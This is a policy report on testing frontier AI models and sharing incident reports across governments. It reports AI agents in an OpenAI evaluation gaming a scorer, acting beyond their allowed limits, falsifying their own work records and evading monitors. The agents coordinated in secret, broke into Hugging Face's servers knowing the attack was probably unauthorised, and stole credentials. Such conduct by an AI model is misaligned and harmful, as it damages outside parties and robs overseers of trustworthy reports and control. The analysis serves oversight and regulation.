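If ten companies each released four models a year, and outsiders tested every model for the Code's four main risks, they would need to do 160 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took a team 20 working days, and a team worked 220 days a year, one team could do 11. The work would therefore require roughly 15 teams, or more if several companies launched models in the same month. Fifteen expert teams would be hard to find today, but governments and companies could surely pay for them within a few years.

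Auditors' dependence on their clients may be the hardest problem to solve, and it has long existed in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing its books, and it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. The Illinois law addresses part of the problem by prohibiting the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and by prohibiting fees that depend on the result. But the company can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. A regulator could prevent that by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fund that all the companies contribute to.

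### Who decides that an evaluator is "qualified"

The leaders want "qualified evaluators", but by the end of 2026 no government appears to have certified anyone as qualified to evaluate frontier models.

Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator. The evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information it needs to see. For testing teams in general, the Code mentions a doctorate or three years of relevant work as signs of competence. The developer must explain its choice to the AI Office, which gives the office a chance to object, though perhaps only after the model is on the market.

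Illinois asks for auditors with "demonstrated competence" and for audits that follow generally accepted standards, without naming a body to judge either. Financial auditors have such standards, but the Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that evaluations of frontier capabilities still lacked technical standards. So a company could hire a weak auditor in good faith and learn only a year later, from the attorney general, that the audit didn't meet the state's requirements.

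The Commission's choice of experts for its own evaluations is the closest thing to official approval. These experts must meet legal criteria for expertise and independence from AI companies, but their appointment covers only work for the Commission and doesn't certify them for developers or other governments.

Two American proposals would go further. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill described by DLA Piper, would have the government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar scheme would work there. With licensing, each company and country would not have to judge every evaluator for itself. But under the federal draft, developers would still hire the licensed firms, so a licence would be better evidence of a firm's competence than of its independence.

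## Common standards and access to evaluation for all countries

A government needs more than another government's licence to decide whether to trust an evaluator's results. The leaders want governments to "further develop and coordinate common standards", and to ensure that countries in every region can draw on expertise and trusted evaluation. The second demand depends on the first, because a country that cannot test a model itself has to rely on someone else's test, and it can do that sensibly only if it knows what the test measured.

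### What a common standard would have to fix

Anyone writing a common standard for testing frontier models would have to answer these questions:

1. Which models does it cover? The compute thresholds in European and Californian law already differ tenfold.
2. Which risks must testers examine? The EU's Code of Practice names four, including cyberattacks and loss of control, while China's tests are mostly about what a chatbot may say.
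3. How do testers run and score each test?
4. What result obliges a developer or a government to do something?
5. Does one country accept another country's result?

Governments have made the most progress on the third question and hardly any on the last two.

The rules for sharing chemical safety data are a possible model for answering the fifth. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory used agreed methods and passed inspections. Other countries can join the scheme, and South Africa and Singapore have. AI has no similar scheme, so passing tests in Singapore doesn't count towards a developer's legal obligations in the EU.

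### How two evaluators can disagree about one model

The Chinese company Z.ai released the model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights, which means anyone can download and run it. British and American government testers both measured how good it was at cyberattacks.

The British account, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

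The American testers used different tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and 39.3% on a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI combined these and other results statistically, and it too placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6.

The two institutes therefore broadly agree. But suppose a common standard required stricter safeguards for any model that scored above 30% on a recognised cyber test. Two evaluators could then correctly reach opposite conclusions about GLM-5.2, because it scores above 30% on the puzzles but not on ExploitBench.

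The model's refusal rate depends just as much on the choice of test. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks and were not framed as malicious.

Even with the same model and tasks, the result depends on how much computing the tester allows. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect using a "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the cyber time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. These models would therefore cross a threshold of one working day only under the higher cap.

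Test results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, feeds their output back to it and keeps the work going. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models, on a scale where 1 means very consistent. The figure was 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on another, though the lower estimate is very uncertain. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used a benchmark of general assistant tasks, found differences of around 30 percentage points and concluded that comparing two models under two different scaffolds is nearly meaningless.

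CAISI notes that its scores on a well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and token cap. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for formatting answers lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%.

One remedy is for institutes to test models together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British and American institutes did this with Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, using ExploitBench as a shared test.

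### The existing machinery

Several bodies already work on common standards or on the evidence behind them. None of them can order a developer to test a model.

| Body or process | Main product | Does it bind anyone? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of government institutes | Joint tests and a guide for evaluators | No | Member | Not a member |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies' reports about themselves | No | Takes part | Outside the G7 |
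| ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies | Standards for managing and testing AI | Only where a law or contract requires them | Takes part | Takes part |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Standards supporting the EU AI Act | No, but following them can bring a legal advantage | Not a member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel | A yearly report on the evidence | No | Voted against its membership | Voted for its membership |
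| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Meetings | No | May attend | May attend |

The network of institutes comes closest to what the leaders want. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

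The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has used its joint tests mostly to study testing methods. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same sets of questions. Their experts met weekly and recorded every setting so that the network could discuss how the settings affected the results. A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

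*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, on AI agents. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. In the other, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time, while Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and raising the randomness setting worsened the results of only one model. On about half of the tasks in the easier set, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so the result of a single attempt would have depended heavily on chance.

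The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the third used test software that CAISI had written. The network was studying how to test agents, and the report on the third exercise identifies the models only by letters, so a government could not have used the report to decide whether to worry about a particular product.

In July 2026 the network finished its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). Much of it is good laboratory practice. The guide recommends that evaluators keep three separate sets of questions: a handful for exploring, most of the rest for adjusting the method, and perhaps 20 to 30% left untouched until the final run. They should also repeat each question, keep full logs, and record the model's version, host and settings, and whether the safeguards were on. If two institutes did all this, they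 could at least find out why their results differed.

But the guide covers only tests that software scores automatically. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measures of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and the interpretation of results. That leaves out most of what matters for the frontier risks in the leaders' preamble, though AISI expects the members to turn to testing agents next.

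The OECD runs the Hiroshima framework, which is named after the G7's work on AI under Japan's presidency in 2023. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in spring 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a Korean preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not take part. Companies write the answers in their own words, with no minimum score or outside audit, so the answers help a reader learn about a company's procedures but not compare two models.

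ISO and the IEC have made the most progress on management standards. Their ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and keep improving. Private certifiers can check whether a company meets the standard, and Anthropic has been certified since January 2025. Certification is evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but it does not show whether the company's latest model can break into a bank's computer systems.

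The European standards could have more legal effect. If the Commission endorses a standard for general-purpose models, a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching duties in the AI Act. So far, work on the standards has concentrated on high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and it ran so late that the EU gave the missing standards as a reason for postponing the duties on those systems. For now, the Code of Practice fills the gap for frontier models. It requires evaluations that other people can reproduce and whose results hold outside the test, but it does not specify which tests to use.

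The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts, who include Americans and Chinese, serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and presents its report to the Dialogue, a yearly meeting whose first session the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body tests models or writes technical standards. But Kazakhstan and South Africa have a right to take part in the Dialogue, whereas they would have to persuade the network to admit them.

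### One standard now, or later?

Two days after the leaders' launch, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for common standards. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman wanted standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Dario Amodei wanted global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

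A developer would understandably prefer one standard to twenty. If each of the twenty countries tested a new model for each of the Code's four risks, and each test took one team 20 working days, the 80 tests would take that team more than seven years. Four tests that every country accepted would take about four months. Governments also have a strong reason to prefer a common standard, because there are so few good evaluators.

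The other main argument is that developers could otherwise seek out the country with the weakest rules. This worry seems a little exaggerated for products sold in Europe, because the AI Act applies wherever the company is based. It is much more serious for open-weight models, because once a model can be downloaded in one country, people everywhere can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. It is also serious for models that a company uses only internally, since the company can choose where to use them.

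The case against fixing a standard now is that tests go out of date extremely fast. In the network's third exercise, doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed the success rate, and the two models gained little beyond the first million. Based on that result, a committee could reasonably have written 2.5 million into a standard. But AISI has since found that models solve some tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and that no model it tested finished the simulated company network with less than 30 million. Newer models also gain more from a higher cap than older ones, so the error from a 2.5 million cap would have grown with each release.

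The tasks also become too easy as models improve. The best ExploitBench score in CAISI's July 2026 results was 57.2%. By 1 September, OpenAI was reporting 100% for Astra. The two set-ups may have differed, but a treaty that had adopted ExploitBench as the global cyber test that summer would have needed a new test by autumn. The newest models also solve nearly all the longest tasks in UK AISI's short cyber set.

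Requiring everyone to use the same test also gives everyone the same blind spots. Only a second evaluator, using different scenarios, found that Astra would attack targets outside its task. Developers could also train their models for a test they knew was coming.

These objections apply to fixing the tasks, the caps and the pass marks, but not to fixing what an evaluator must record and disclose. Governments could agree on recording and disclosure rules straight away, since the network's guide already contains most of them. They could also agree to report results at several token caps instead of one, as AISI now does. Pass marks are harder to agree on, but without them a standard would only govern how reports are written, because it would not specify which results require action. Somebody would need the authority to set the marks and change them every few months, and none of the bodies in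 the table has that authority.

### Which signatories can test a model

Set against the network's membership, the launch list of the President of the Republic of Finland divides as follows:

- Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore are members themselves.
- Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain have a share in the EU's membership, through the AI Office.
- Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates have neither.

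Sharing the AI Office is less useful to the eight governments than each having its own institute, because they can urge the Office to test a model but cannot require it to.

Members also differ in capacity. Kenya helped analyse the hacking tests but did not run them. It made a more distinctive contribution to the fraud strand, with ten tasks on matters such as phishing and impersonation, and the work in Kiswahili. One of the two models tested officially supported only three of the nine languages (English, French and Hindi), but people in Nairobi will still use such models in Kiswahili. An institute in London or Washington would probably not think to test that first.

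Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa do not appear to have a public institute that tests frontier models. Kazakhstan has a ministry for AI and a national supercomputer, so it may need evaluators more than computing power. The University of Cape Town hosts an African research hub on AI safety, funded by British and Canadian development money, which could supply people for a South African institute. Moldova would get a share in the EU's AI Office if it joined the EU.

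The computing may cost less than the leaders feared. AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts each and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, use at most 875 million tokens. AISI paid about $85 per 100 million tokens to run Opus 4.6 on its simulated network. At that price the whole set would cost around $750, or $15,000 with a cap of 50 million, and Moldova could afford either amount.

Software is not much of an obstacle, because the British and Singaporean institutes give away their testing tools, Inspect and Moonshot. France's institute has also advised evaluators with few resources to identify the decision the test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

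Downloads don't give a small country staff who know how to attack a network, or the test tasks that an institute keeps secret so that models can't train on them. The country also needs the developer's agreement to get the best American models without their safeguards. It can test GLM-5.2 as thoroughly as it likes, but it may have only a customer's access to Claude or ChatGPT.

Most of the money on offer is for AI capacity in general. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a $3 billion global fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. China also runs training for developing countries. Neither scheme is mainly about testing frontier models, and the leaders' statement contains no pledge of money.

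Smaller countries will therefore keep relying on other people's results, which they may not consider "trusted". Kazakhstan, for example, might reasonably hesitate to accept an American agency's comparison of American and Chinese models. CAISI's verdict on GLM-5.2 is more believable because a British institute reached a similar one using its own tasks, and because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work. Nobody can repeat tests of closed models without permission. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about methods, but accepts that evaluators must keep some cyber and weapons material secret. A government that relies on tests involving secret material would need at least one person whom the testers allow to see it.

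Norway has taken a bilateral route. On 12 November 2026 its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Oslo. UK AISI and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's centre for AI, intend to share good practice in security, testing and evaluation, as well as knowledge of advanced models' capabilities and risks. The two countries' security agencies are to help with cybersecurity.

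This could be useful quickly, since Norway can learn from an institute that has tested frontier models since 2023. But the ministers committed only to "explore" these areas. The text creates no legal obligations, makes cooperation subject to available resources and includes no promise that Norway will see unreleased models or confidential results. Norway is also a wealthy neighbour and military ally of Britain. South Africa or Moldova could ask for a similar arrangement, but UK AISI has limited staff to lend, and separate agreements with such countries would probably take more staff time than admitting them to the network.

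## Reporting serious safety incidents and sharing the reports

The twenty leaders call for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", which includes governments telling each other when a model does something dangerous. Britain and Norway's joint text doesn't require this, though the two governments may exchange what they know about advanced models.

Before a report can help a government on another continent, several things have to happen in order:

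1. Someone notices the event.
2. The company judges it serious enough to report.
3. The company sends a report to an authority before a deadline.
4. The authority, or somebody it trusts, investigates the cause.
5. The authority passes on what it has learned to others who need it.

The word "shared" refers to the last step in this chain, while existing laws deal mostly with what a company must report and how fast. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body, treats incident reporting, information sharing and incident response as separate, and suggests learning from aviation and nuclear energy. Separating them matters in practice because a company whose servers are under attack needs a phone call within the hour, while a regulator looking for patterns can wait a few weeks for a careful report.

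### What counts as an incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets this deadline in days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Its reports should cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and any pattern of near misses.

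California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a narrower list. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- someone gets at, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, in the law's sense of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
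- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and nobody was hurt, the item on weights would not require the developer to report the theft. The European Code, by contrast, names the theft of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the developer five days to report it.

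New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California gives them 15 days, a difference that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, accounts differed on when the 72 hours begin. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), they begin once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only once one definitely has. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote that they begin when the company itself determines that an incident has occurred. The second version would be much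 weaker, because a company could take weeks to make that determination.

The OECD's common reporting framework, from February 2025, is a form rather than a law. Its 29 fields, most of them optional, cover matters such as what happened, who was harmed, and what the AI system was for. The OECD's definition of an incident resembles the EU's but expressly covers the development of AI as well as its use. The OECD also has a category for *hazards*, events that could plausibly have led to harm.

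| | EU AI Act with the Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is reportable | Death and serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Death or injury from tampering with weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Largely as in California | Harms like those in the EU's list, and hazards |
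| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | None |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Whichever body a country chooses |
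| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Similar to California's | Left to each country |
| Route to other governments | Regulators abroad that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU | US federal government only | No foreign recipient named | A common format, but no duty to exchange reports |

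Members of the public can also use New York's reporting mechanism, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, and California's law has the same provision. This is an advantage of the American channels because an outsider can report something that the developer has missed or would rather not mention. The form covers the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

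### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate running copy of a model, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. The agents were supposed to work alone. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined in.

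Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages in an internal service that all the agents used. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July.

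Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of them organised to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part. Some reasoned that the company was outside their task and that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and Wijk's team found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

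The check that worried the agents didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the agents could have submitted it days earlier and passed.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident also affected a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of another, unnamed service. A week later, agents broke into part of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that was meant to catch them.

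The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account. The 27 June alert comes from Axios' summary of the company's technical report, and the conference talk comes from Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; around this time an internal team sees such activity |
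| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | The shared service fails; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the message board, and agents start a new one |
| 11–12 July | Main attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual credentials leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
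| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| Date not public | OpenAI notifies the AI Office |
| 2 August | The European Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 5 August | Two OpenAI employees describe the incident at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues publish theirs |
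| September | The UN's scientific panel on AI issues a brief in the wake of the incidents |

OpenAI took much longer to notice the problem than to disclose it. The alert that led to a proper investigation came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, and the public announcement came two days after the alert. The legal deadlines start only when a company knows about an incident, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference. Better internal communication might have helped, because the team that saw the activity in late May had not made its importance clear to the people who handled the outage in July. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

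The attack also does not seem to have ended because OpenAI intervened. It died down on 12 July, when many agents' runs stopped for reasons Wijk's team could not establish.

Detecting this kind of behaviour is hard even when the agents write openly about it, as many of these did. Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the think tank CEP, points out that reading one suspicious transcript afterwards is very different from picking it out of millions as they are written. If a monitor wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, a million transcripts would produce 1,000 false alarms. An outage first prompted OpenAI's security team to act.

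### Whether the law required a report

Under the AI Act, the answer depends on what counts as serious harm. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is unlikely to qualify as critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is the best fit, since the agents took over servers, copied private code and left a large clean-up. The event fits much better under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline, but the Act's definition doesn't mention such breaches, and a voluntary code cannot widen it. A company could argue that stolen code and expensive repairs fall short of "serious harm to property", though most regulators would probably disagree.

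The other difficulty is that the reporting duty may not cover unreleased models. Küsters concludes that the incident likely falls outside the duty, because it happened during testing and the main model was never on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* takes the opposite view, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. Sol played a smaller part in the incident. OpenAI says that Sol agents repeated one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Act's recitals also support applying the duty, because they refer to a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model".

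In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) also considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. That seems the best reading. OpenAI probably had to report the break-in, but the case for this is strong largely because a released model happened to take part. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting it.

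If the Code's five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the initial report was due by 25 July. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office under the Act, while a member of the European Parliament said that the EU had learned of the break-in from a blog post. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI sent its notice between 22 and 25 July, after the blog post appeared but still within the deadline. The reporting duty already applied, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

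The result is different under California's law, which has no general exemption for unreleased models. The research model could be covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, but OpenAI has not published how many it used. Even then, three of the law's four kinds of incident require physical injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused neither. OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days, but the law counts loss of control only when it kills or injures someone.

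That leaves deception of the developer. The agents falsified parts of their records to mislead a scorer that OpenAI ran, and they put a great deal of effort into hiding how they had obtained their answers. The exclusion for evaluations, which OpenAI could invoke, covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to measure whether a model can exploit software flaws, not whether agents would tamper with their transcripts.

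Whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to settle. The falsifications were small, and the scorer didn't perform the check they were meant to defeat. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would be hard to explain to a Californian court if the company denied that it had a duty to report. The argument for such a duty is reasonable but far from certain. If there was a duty, and OpenAI recognised the deception by 20 July, it had until 4 August to report it.

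New York's law was not yet in force. Its definition is so close to California's that it would have raised the same doubt about deception, with far less time to resolve it.

The OECD's definitions fit these events most easily. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, classes the break-in as an incident because a malfunction during testing led directly to a cyberattack. The agents' messages in May, sent before the agents had harmed anyone outside OpenAI, would have been a hazard. A report would have been most useful then, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 clearly required one.

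### Reports filed in 2026

The report to the AI Office about Hugging Face is the year's best-documented filing, yet the public doesn't know its date or contents. Two other incidents at OpenAI show how much reporting depends on how the company interprets "serious".

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and, over two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed a filing about the wiki and said such reports were "not just a tick-box". But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki, and links to an earlier Euractiv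 article on the same "tick-box" warning.

The two outlets therefore seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from the same remarks. Perhaps Regnier was confirming the Hugging Face report and someone thought the answer was about the wiki. Euractiv's version is slightly more credible because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents, but the Commission could easily clear this up.

The other case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software. On 11 September independent researchers wrote that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal incident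 report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty rather narrowly.

It may also be reading the Act correctly. Nobody has shown that either incident caused serious harm to people, property or infrastructure, so the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover them. The better criticism is that the definition is too narrow. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate through somebody else's website, and regulators would have wanted to know that before July. A sensible rule would also require a report when a model reaches outside systems without permission or evades its monitoring, even if nobody is harmed.

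OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 September, when it disclosed further cases of its models doing unexpected things and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that OpenAI had incident plans specific to AI safety, with set thresholds for escalation, but found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

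Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the summer that their models had broken into real systems during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three outside organisations were affected in Anthropic's case. It is not publicly known whether either company filed a formal report with the AI Office. The Commission also requests information itself. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, told the AI Act's scientific panel that in its first information requests the Commission had asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

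No incident report filed under California's law has become public. This is weak evidence that none have been filed, since the state must withhold them from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary from 1 January 2027, and the first should give some information about incidents the office has reviewed, without naming companies.

### Reasons for caution

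A broad duty could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Frontier models do strange things in testing every day, and the same event can fall under laws on AI, cybersecurity and data protection at once. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents with high-risk AI systems is meant to limit such overlaps and the resulting "reporting fatigue", according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

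This is mostly a design problem. The July attack involved 700 agents but needed only one report. Companies could report grave events individually and near misses in a quarterly table, much as the Code already allows them to describe patterns. NASA's confidential system for American pilots and crews handles far larger numbers, receiving tens of thousands of reports a year. Experts also seem to think reporting is worth the effort. In the survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 70% to 91% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that disclosing incidents, near misses and security threats would effectively reduce that risk.

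Legal exposure is harder to dismiss, because a frank report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes how 15 American states had told OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena, before the company published its findings. Given that, a cautious lawyer would advise the next company to write as little as possible.

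Existing laws offer some reassurance to companies worried about liability for incidents they report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In New York, Hochul sought to "dampen the sting of liability", in Berman and Oberfield's phrase, by letting companies distinguish what they controlled from what third parties controlled. But companies that break the reporting rules for high-risk systems face fines and possibly civil claims from users, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. A large frontier developer that fails to report risks the usual penalties under the AI Act and SB 53.

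None of this stops a plaintiff from demanding the report itself. Aviation offers a useful precedent, because American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages but lets the parties prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would keep a company's candid report from being used against it in such lawsuits, though the company could still be held liable for its conduct. The rule should not cover a company that first hid the incident.

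Reports can also reveal vulnerabilities. An account of the July attack detailed enough to help engineers could also help criminals repeat it. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has nonetheless called for a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did. In July he also asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

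Security researchers have long dealt with this by first telling whoever can fix the flaw and publishing only after it is repaired. OpenAI told the maker of its internal software about one flaw when it rebuilt the service on 8 July, seven weeks before its full public report. A regulator can receive the complete account during those weeks and release a shorter one later. Publishing the most important lesson of the July case, that agents meant to work separately could communicate through a shared service, would have helped an attacker very little.

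### Getting a report to another government

The risk of leaks grows with every government that receives a report, and some governments might prefer to exploit an unrepaired flaw. These risks are probably the best reason "shared" cannot mean that every signatory gets everything.

At present most of them would receive no incident reports. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. California's SB 53 lets state officials pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but it does not mention foreign governments. California could therefore send the federal government a report about a model used in Kenya, and Kenya would see it only if the federal government chose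 to share it.

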